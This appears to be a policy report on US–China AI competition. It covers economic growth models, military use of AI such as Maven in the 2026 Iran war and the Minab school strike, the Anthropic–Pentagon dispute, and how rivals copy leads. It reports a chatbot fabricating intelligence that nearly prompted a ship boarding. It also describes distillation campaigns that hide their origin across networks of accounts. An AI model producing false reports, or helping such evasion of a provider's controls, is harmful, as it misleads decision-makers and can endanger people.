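| 6.8% | 30 | 8% | 26% |
| 10% | 17 | 14% | 28% |
| 20% | 7 | 36% | 31% |

The first row uses a more cautious estimate of what AI might do. A growth model from RAND, an American research organisation, covers 2025 to 2045 and suggests that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Pruet and colleagues cite a much faster scenario, modelled by the research group Epoch AI, in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far.

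Even at 20 per cent growth, a two-year head start leaves the country well short of half the world economy. Once its rivals grow at the same rate, it keeps what it gained but stops pulling away. The result depends mostly on how quickly rivals catch up, which has varied widely in the past. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Britain's industrial lead over Mali has lasted two centuries, while Japan and China grew quickly by adopting technologies that others had developed.

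### When a lead compounds

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, also from RAND, modelled what makes the difference between a lead that fades and one that grows. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in hardware. If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, the quality gap *x* and the usage gap *z* change at these rates:

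change in *x* = *a* × *x* + *β* × *z*

change in *z* = *ρ* × *x* + *b* × *z*

The numbers *a* and *b* are negative if leads tend to erode, for instance because rivals copy. *β* measures how much wider use improves the technology, and *ρ* measures how much improvements in the technology encourage wider use. When *a* and *b* are both negative, the lead still grows if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *a* × *b*. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *a* and *b* are −0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are 0.9. *β* × *ρ* is then 0.81 and *a* × *b* is 0.04, so the lead compounds even though rivals copy quickly and AI doesn't improve itself. In another, *a* and *b* are −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1, and the lead fades.

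Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs returned to parity in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years.

That second result depends heavily on the ranges. Sytsma let *a* vary from −0.30 to 0.50, and a positive value means that a lead in AI research reinforces itself. About five in eight of the simulations therefore assumed what the inventor's theory requires. Of the 2,024 simulations that ended in a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *a*. Such a gap appeared in nearly four in five of the simulations with self-reinforcing research and in only about one in twenty of the others.

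The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, works reliably and stays under control. It is more useful for identifying what to watch than for estimating the odds of dominance. For example, it suggests that late action is much less likely to work when the leader's research is self-reinforcing. Sytsma tested a strong policy of denying the leader technology and hardware, starting once the leader was five times richer. The policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12 per cent of cases with it.

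### The adopter's advantage

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the contest is mainly about adoption. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), his testimony to a US Senate committee, distinguishes a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations through its economy. He says a country that innovates well but spreads innovations poorly has a "diffusion deficit". The Soviet Union had one, and observers who counted its scientific achievements overrated its prospects.

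Ding draws on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, as Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) explains. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in much of chemistry, but American manufacturers did more to spread machine tools, which cut and shape metal, from making guns to making sewing machines and bicycles. Electricity took decades to produce its larger gains. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

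If Ding is right, being first matters less because countries can use what others invent. He cites an estimate that 93 per cent of the productivity gains in a group of rich countries came from knowledge developed abroad. The biggest winner from AI might even be a country that builds no frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) gives equal weight to labour markets, public finances and a society's readiness for change.

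The theory is weak because it generalises from technologies that could not help with their own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, whereas an AI system may be able to rewrite a firm's software and train its staff. That would shorten the delay on which Ding's argument relies but not remove it, since a hospital would still need permission to change how it treats patients and a manufacturer would still have to buy machines. In Sytsma's model, wide adoption can itself produce a lead that compounds, so the two theories can both be true.

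### What AI has done to output so far

Software is a good place to test this because AI is more advanced there than in most fields and each stage of the work leaves a record. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

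Developers who used the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits, which are saved batches of changes, and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but put out only 30 per cent more releases. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software directly.

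Demirer and colleagues blame the later stages, where people still review the code and decide what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which the two start with equal weight, this gives

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code and *H* the amount of human review, both starting at 1. If the code doubles and the review stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If the code increases without limit, output still rises by only 26 per cent.

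Users have gained even less than one would expect from the release figures. The researchers found more new apps across four large marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

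Matching may miss some differences between adopters and other developers, but there is experimental evidence that the effect on individual tasks is real. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three field experiments in which companies gave an early AI assistant to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Those who used it completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though the estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 6 to 46 per cent.

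For now, this evidence favours Ding's view. A country with better models will not produce proportionately more finished goods, and a rival that reorganises its firms well could get more out of weaker models. But the bottleneck may not last. Demirer suggests easing it with smaller teams and more staff for the final stages, and AI systems that can reliably review and test code would ease it directly.

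### American and Chinese strategies

American policy puts more emphasis on the frontier. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Most of the money is private. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion over three years.

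Chinese leaders talk more about using AI to strengthen the rest of the economy. According to Williams (2025), President Xi Jinping expects "new productive forces", mainly AI, to sustain high growth. The government's AI Plus initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, research, education and public services. Robotics is a priority in the latest five-year plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chan says that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Many Chinese companies also let anyone download their models, which has made the models popular abroad, although American companies earn far more from theirs.

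The American and Chinese approaches differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack chips and capital, and CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. The American plan notes that a shortage of good American open models helps Chinese ones spread.

A strategy of adopting AI also doesn't guarantee that adoption will succeed. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from another Washington think tank, doubts that China has an advantage in diffusion. Ding's figures support that doubt. On indicators from 2020, China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for diffusion, against 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he advises the United States to use its strength in diffusion by "running fast" instead of restricting China. But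 his figures are old. In 2023 he also thought that Chinese language models were years behind, while Chan now puts the gap at several months or more.

China's clearest economic advantage may be in construction. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and in four years it has built the equivalent of the American power grid. American AI companies warn of a growing shortage of electricity for data centres. In Sytsma's simulations without self-reinforcing research, 80 of the 82 hundredfold gaps came from a leader that kept reinvesting its income in hardware. A country that can build power stations and factories quickly is well placed to reinvest in this way, even if its models are some months behind.

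## How usable has AI been as a military instrument?

Economic growth would strengthen an army slowly, but armed forces can also use AI directly. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is already used regularly in war, and the United States used it in almost all of its strikes on Iran in 2026. The effect of this use is harder to judge, and the war on Iran provides the best evidence so far.

### What AI does for an army

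Modern armed forces collect more images and signals than their analysts can examine. Object-recognition software can search satellite pictures and drone video for vehicles or missile launchers and show analysts the parts worth looking at. This allows the same number of analysts to watch a larger area.

AI also helps choose what to attack. The main American system for this is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven also classifies targets, recommends weapons and produces plans for individual strikes. Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for attacking them.

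In planning, the main gain from AI is speed. Staff officers used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check it against the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The American military is also adopting AI for budgeting, logistics and supply chains, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The likely gain is lower costs. For example, better forecasts of which spare parts a squadron will need reduce transport and storage costs. There is much less public evidence about these uses, though they could matter as much as targeting in a long war.

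In drone warfare, AI mostly affects how many drones a force can use effectively. A drone that recognises its target can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot, and one pilot may be able to manage several such drones at once.

Only some of this is frontier AI. Software that recognises objects or merges data can be far simpler than a model such as Claude, so Maven's record is only partial evidence of how useful a lead in frontier AI is.

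### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By 6 April American forces had struck 13,000 targets, or about 350 a day. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the military. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

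These figures do not measure what AI contributed. Nearly every strike went through Maven because it had become the main system, and there is no comparison with the same campaign planned by hand. Producing target lists faster is also useful only to a military with enough aircraft and missiles to strike the targets. The reduction from hours to minutes is better evidence of AI's contribution, because staff previously did that task themselves.

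Saving time does not necessarily improve decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the Pentagon project from which Maven grew, worries that ambitious officers will use the extra time to make more decisions instead of better ones. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a Stanford workshop (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*).

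### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Because the Pentagon has not released its investigation, much of what we know comes from officials who described it to reporters anonymously.

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019. But the analyst's tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).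 Others reviewed the building several times in the following years without correcting the database. Maven therefore received the school labeled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

The human checks that might have caught the mistake were weak. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, though a review might not have exposed the mistake. Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

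AI therefore played a narrower part in the strike than some accounts suggest. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Whether Claude had any role is also not publicly known. Planners working by hand could have bombed the same building from the same record. AI seems to have contributed by speeding up the process and giving some people the impression that the software was checking the data.

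Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, because the company cannot see exactly how the military uses its models. He added that a human makes the final decision, and that he thought the military had followed this principle. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has also said that humans keep final authority. The Pentagon has said only that the incident remains under investigation.

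Having a human make the final decision is a limited safeguard. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. They may therefore approve whatever the system recommends. At Minab, the underlying record was wrong before anyone saw the recommendation.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

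The software at Minab worked from bad data, but in another incident that spring a chatbot produced the false information itself. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that the American military had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

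An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

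CNN, which broke the story, could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but a boarding might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic protest.

Even so, the incident shows how such an error could cause escalation. Chinese leaders would have seen armed Americans board a Chinese ship on a false charge, and would not have known that a chatbot had invented it. They could reasonably have concluded that their ships were unsafe no matter how China behaved. Deterrence depends on assuring an adversary that it will be safe if it shows restraint, and mistakes of this kind weaken that assurance.

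Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the chatbot made its error under direct human supervision. The analyst did not catch the mistake, and probably made it harder for others to catch by putting it into a format that officers are used to trusting. Other people rechecked in time to stop the boarding, but that safeguard may not be dependable. Intelligence experts cited in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* say that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output.

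### Tactical success and political stalemate

The campaign against Iran destroyed a great deal but did not bring victory. Khamenei's son now leads the country. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in July Cooper reportedly told his superiors in Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". Iran was still attacking American forces and merchant ships in November.

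Iran's main means of pressure is the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply passed before the war. Iran declared the strait closed to "hostile" shipping on the first day. By the end of November, public tracking data showed 5.4 crossings a day, about 6 per cent of the earlier 84.8, according to International Business Times' *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. The true number is probably higher, because the data leave out ships that switch off their tracking signals. Centcom says more than 4,000 commercial vessels have crossed under American protection in recent months, but that equals only about 47 days of traffic at the earlier rate.

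Iran also still has ways to attack. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) finds more reported attacks in October and November than in earlier months of the war. American forces have been intercepting around a dozen Iranian drones a day, and the fighting has stretched their stocks of munitions, according to The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz said to reach highest intensity since summer*. The Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* puts American losses at 69 Reapers, the large drones that the United States uses for surveillance and strikes. That is roughly a quarter of the fleet, and at more than $20 million each, the lost drones cost about $1.4 billion. The war probably also contributed to Republican defeats in the November midterm elections, as President Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged.

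Schelling's distinction between brute force and the power to hurt helps explain the stalemate. American forces could destroy bases and launchers without Iran's cooperation, but normal shipping will return only when shipowners believe that Iran has stopped attacking, and Iran can choose not to stop. Iranian officials privately admit that they cannot take out American warships, but regular hits on tankers are enough to frighten most shipowners away. Iran has also threatened to attack energy infrastructure and oil terminals across the region if the United States attacks Iranian power plants and refineries. This threat is deterrence by punishment from the weaker side, and it does not depend on frontier AI.

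Feldstein thinks leaders have confused fast, large-scale strikes with military victory. AI did not create that confusion. The United States also had overwhelming firepower in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and struggled to get decisive results there without Maven. A more modest conclusion is that a shortage of targets was not why the United States fell short of its aims in Iran.

Faster targeting could matter more in a war whose outcome depends on finding and destroying forces quickly, such as one to stop an invasion fleet. Amodei has given the defence of Taiwan as one reason to develop military AI, and argues that being stronger deters wars. We can learn little about Taiwan from the war on Iran, because Iran was not trying to invade anyone and American strength was not in doubt.

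### Who controls a privately owned model?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon grew out of a close working relationship. The company had supplied models for classified work since 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. That September, they began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

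Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power such weapons. He also thought the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a complete picture of a person's life. He accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Thubron, in *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*, reports that a Pentagon official replied that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". The official's worry makes sense in principle, since a commander cannot base a plan on a tool that may refuse an order. But Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not yet held back the military's use of Claude.

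The Pentagon threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Hegseth announced the label on 27 February and gave the military up to six months to switch to other models. Claude was still part of Maven when the war began the next day.

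Two courts have since ruled differently on parallel designations made under separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed that request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

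*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a MeriTalk article, reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a spokesperson. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a BBC report in Prensa Libre, cites people familiar with the matter who say that American forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran after the end-of-August deadline for stopping. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, says that Claude was so deeply embedded in Maven that removing it quickly would have been difficult.

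When a company supplies an AI model to the military, neither the company nor the government fully controls it. The company decides what the model will do and on what terms to sell it, but may not be able to see how the military uses it. The government can replace a company that refuses its terms, but only slowly, and only while other companies offer good enough models. The Pentagon had that option because it could sign contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. A government with only one capable supplier would have to compromise, find a legal way to force the company to comply, or do without.

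### What limits military use

Longer target lists contain more errors. Suppose one record in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. A list of 50 targets will probably contain no such mistake, while a list of 13,000 will contain about 26. Recognition software also makes errors. Military Times cites Defence Department data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, although newer software may do better.

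Some of this can be fixed. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He also warned that a military that doesn't check the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

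Dependence on data is harder to overcome. Even a much better model could not have used the analyst's note about the school if it had no access to the system holding the note. The Pentagon has been trying for years to upgrade its targeting databases, with repeated delays. Maven may help by putting more information in one place. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). But when everyone relies on the same platform, an uncorrected error can reach more of the people who might otherwise have questioned it.

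The law has restrained military AI only weakly so far. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike on the first day killed 22 people. The findings are not binding but could eventually support cases in international courts, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticizes the United States for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

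Enemies also adapt. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because of camouflage. Iran has turned to attacking merchant ships, which are much easier to hit than American warships, and to sending out unmanned boats to lay mines. American forces destroyed one of these boats on 29 November before it had laid any. They already knew about most of the 13,000 targets they struck in the first weeks, but they may have only a few hours to find a small boat.

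## How quickly can rivals copy a lead in AI?

AI gives a country an advantage in trade or war only while its rivals have nothing comparable. A two-year lead is probably too short to bring economic primacy, and the American lead over China appears to be shorter than that. Rivals can rediscover an advance, read about it, hire the people who made it, steal the model's weights, train their own model on its outputs, or download weights if the developer releases them. What rivals gain depends on which of these routes they use, but none of them supplies chips.

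### Copying the ideas

Knowing that an advance is possible helps a company rediscover it a lot, even though the company may learn little else from the leader. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several other companies had reasoning models within months. One was the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), though the figure for o1 is partly a guess.

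A rival that rediscovers a method may build a less capable system than the original. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, knowing only the outline of its design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. The rival also has to pay for its own experiments and training run. If that run takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead.

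Published research saves rivals from running some experiments themselves, but the leading companies now publish much less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing similar about GPT-4 in 2023. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal research data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could speed up other developers.

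Many Chinese companies still publish detailed technical reports, which American companies can read too. Companies that read these reports also still need to do their own research. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would probably not do if they could just copy published methods.

Now that less research is published, knowledge spreads mainly through people. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that improvements in efficiency were spreading mostly through employees who changed companies. These employees can explain what worked and what failed, but they don't bring their old employer's data or chips. Rivals also have to hire them, and the leading companies can pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers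 who go to American institutions stay there.

Epoch AI doubts that this borrowing can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, because ideas and staff also move from followers to leaders.

### Copying the model

A rival can copy everything a model can do by stealing its weights through a break-in or a bribe, unless the owner's security prevents it. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. But stolen weights don't include the methods for training the next model, so a thief who can't train one falls behind again as soon as the leader releases a better model.

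An open-weight release lets anyone legally download a model's weights for free, and the developer cannot take them back. A country with no AI industry can therefore run a good model once it has the chips. Chan told the House committee in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Developers choose whether to release a model's weights, however. Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta, which once campaigned for open models, has become much less committed to them. As long as the leading American developers keep their strongest models closed, open weights spread only the capabilities of the developers behind them.

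### Distillation

In distillation, a company trains its model to answer like a better one, without access to the better model's weights. It opens accounts with the leading company, sends that company's model a very large number of questions, and trains its own model on the answers.

This was a central issue at the House hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" on 16 April 2026. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. Chan testified that OpenAI and Google had documented similar campaigns, which spread requests over networks of accounts to hide their origin.

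Collecting a rival model's outputs to train on costs little by the AI industry's standards. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI estimates could have produced 100 billion tokens (word fragments). At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost $1.5 million. Transferring R1's reasoning to smaller models took only about 4 billion tokens.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, transfers more ability to larger models. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a test based on a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion weights that learned from R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. For long, complicated tasks, a model usually needs further training through its own trial and error, which the follower has to pay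 for itself. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes distillation as a way for Chinese developers to make gains "at an otherwise impossible speed and scale". Chan told the committee that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain China's progress, and he seems to be right. DeepSeek, for example, has designed a way of processing long texts that needs less computation and memory, and other Chinese companies have adopted it. It could not have learned this from Claude's answers, because a model's answers do not reveal how its designers built it. CNAS may still be right about speed, since distillation lets a company use less of its compute to produce training data and more for other things.

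### Falling costs

A rival can match a given capability later, even without access to the leader's model, because training gets cheaper. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. These figures imply that costs fell three- to fourfold a year.

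Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling AI development costs. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance, because it costs less each year. The performance effect is that the leader can also build better models, because a given budget buys more performance each year. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on a model and a follower can afford $100 million. When costs have fallen tenfold, the follower can build that model, but the leader can then spend $1 billion on one that would originally have cost $10 billion.

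The delay is easy to calculate. Let *b* be the follower's budget as a share of the leader's, and *k* the factor by which the cost of a given capability falls each year. After *t* years the capability costs 1/*k*^*t* of what the leader paid, and the follower can afford it when that equals *b*. So

lag = ln(1/*b*) / ln(*k*)

A follower with a tenth of the budget lags by about 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year. If distillation makes the follower's money go *d* times as far, *b* × *d* replaces *b*. If the follower's budget also grows by a factor of *g* each year, *k* × *g* replaces *k*.

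| Follower with a tenth of the leader's budget | Lag |
|---|---|
| Costs fall threefold a year | 2.1 years |
| Costs only halve each year, because leaders keep their methods secret | 3.3 years |
| Costs fall threefold, and distillation makes money go three times as far | 1.1 years |
| Costs fall threefold, and the follower's budget triples each year | 1.0 years |
| Costs fall threefold, with both distillation and the growing budget | 7 months |

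A budget that triples every year is plausible. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies hasn't changed much, so Chinese budgets would have grown at a similar rate. The last row is also close to the lag that researchers have measured, although the inputs are so rough that the match may be luck.

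In this model, the follower catches up only if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain and others can catch up. General-purpose AI systems have no such ceiling in sight. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models can do more and more valuable tasks.

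Whether a lead matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that in a contest such as high-speed trading, being slightly better than the opponent can win most of the reward. A country that wants AI to speed up its hospitals loses much less by using last year's model.

### How far behind the followers are

Several organisations have tried to measure the lag directly. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, an American government body, run their own tests of AI models. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which appear below, are open-weight models from Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

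| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed, average for early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed models, all capabilities | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 behind closed models, cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open models behind closed, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
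| Open models behind closed, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later estimated, in October 2026, that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the four-month figure suggests that China was unusually close in early 2026.

The difference between public and private tests is a reason to distrust the shorter estimates. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are.

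The measured lag also depends on which earlier model one compares a follower with, because a follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier leading models, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, between GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 in November 2025. Kimi was therefore eight months behind if compared with GPT-5, or five if compared with Gemini 3 Pro.

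The gap between American and Chinese models can seem to disappear when it is measured in test scores instead of time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' top models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. But a few points on a test may represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year.

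Most of these figures compare models that the public can use. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is probably longer. But followers' models have become good enough for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

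### Why a short lag can still matter

A seven-month lag matters more when AI is progressing faster. One measure of that progress is the time horizon, which METR uses to track how difficult a task a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

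METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If progress continues at that rate, the gap between a leader and a follower seven months behind is

2^(7 / 3.6) ≈ 3.8

so a leader that can handle tasks of 27 hours faces a rival that can handle tasks of about seven. Progress used to be slower. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023 and about 197 days over its whole record. A seven-month lag is about a threefold gap at 131 days and a twofold gap at 197. Epoch's index has accelerated in a similar way, from 6 points a year for models without reasoning to 14 a year at the frontier since reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI.

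A follower whose AI can only complete shorter tasks cannot make up for this just by running more copies. METR counts a task as long only if people could not easily split it into independent pieces, for example when each repair to a complex program exposes another fault.

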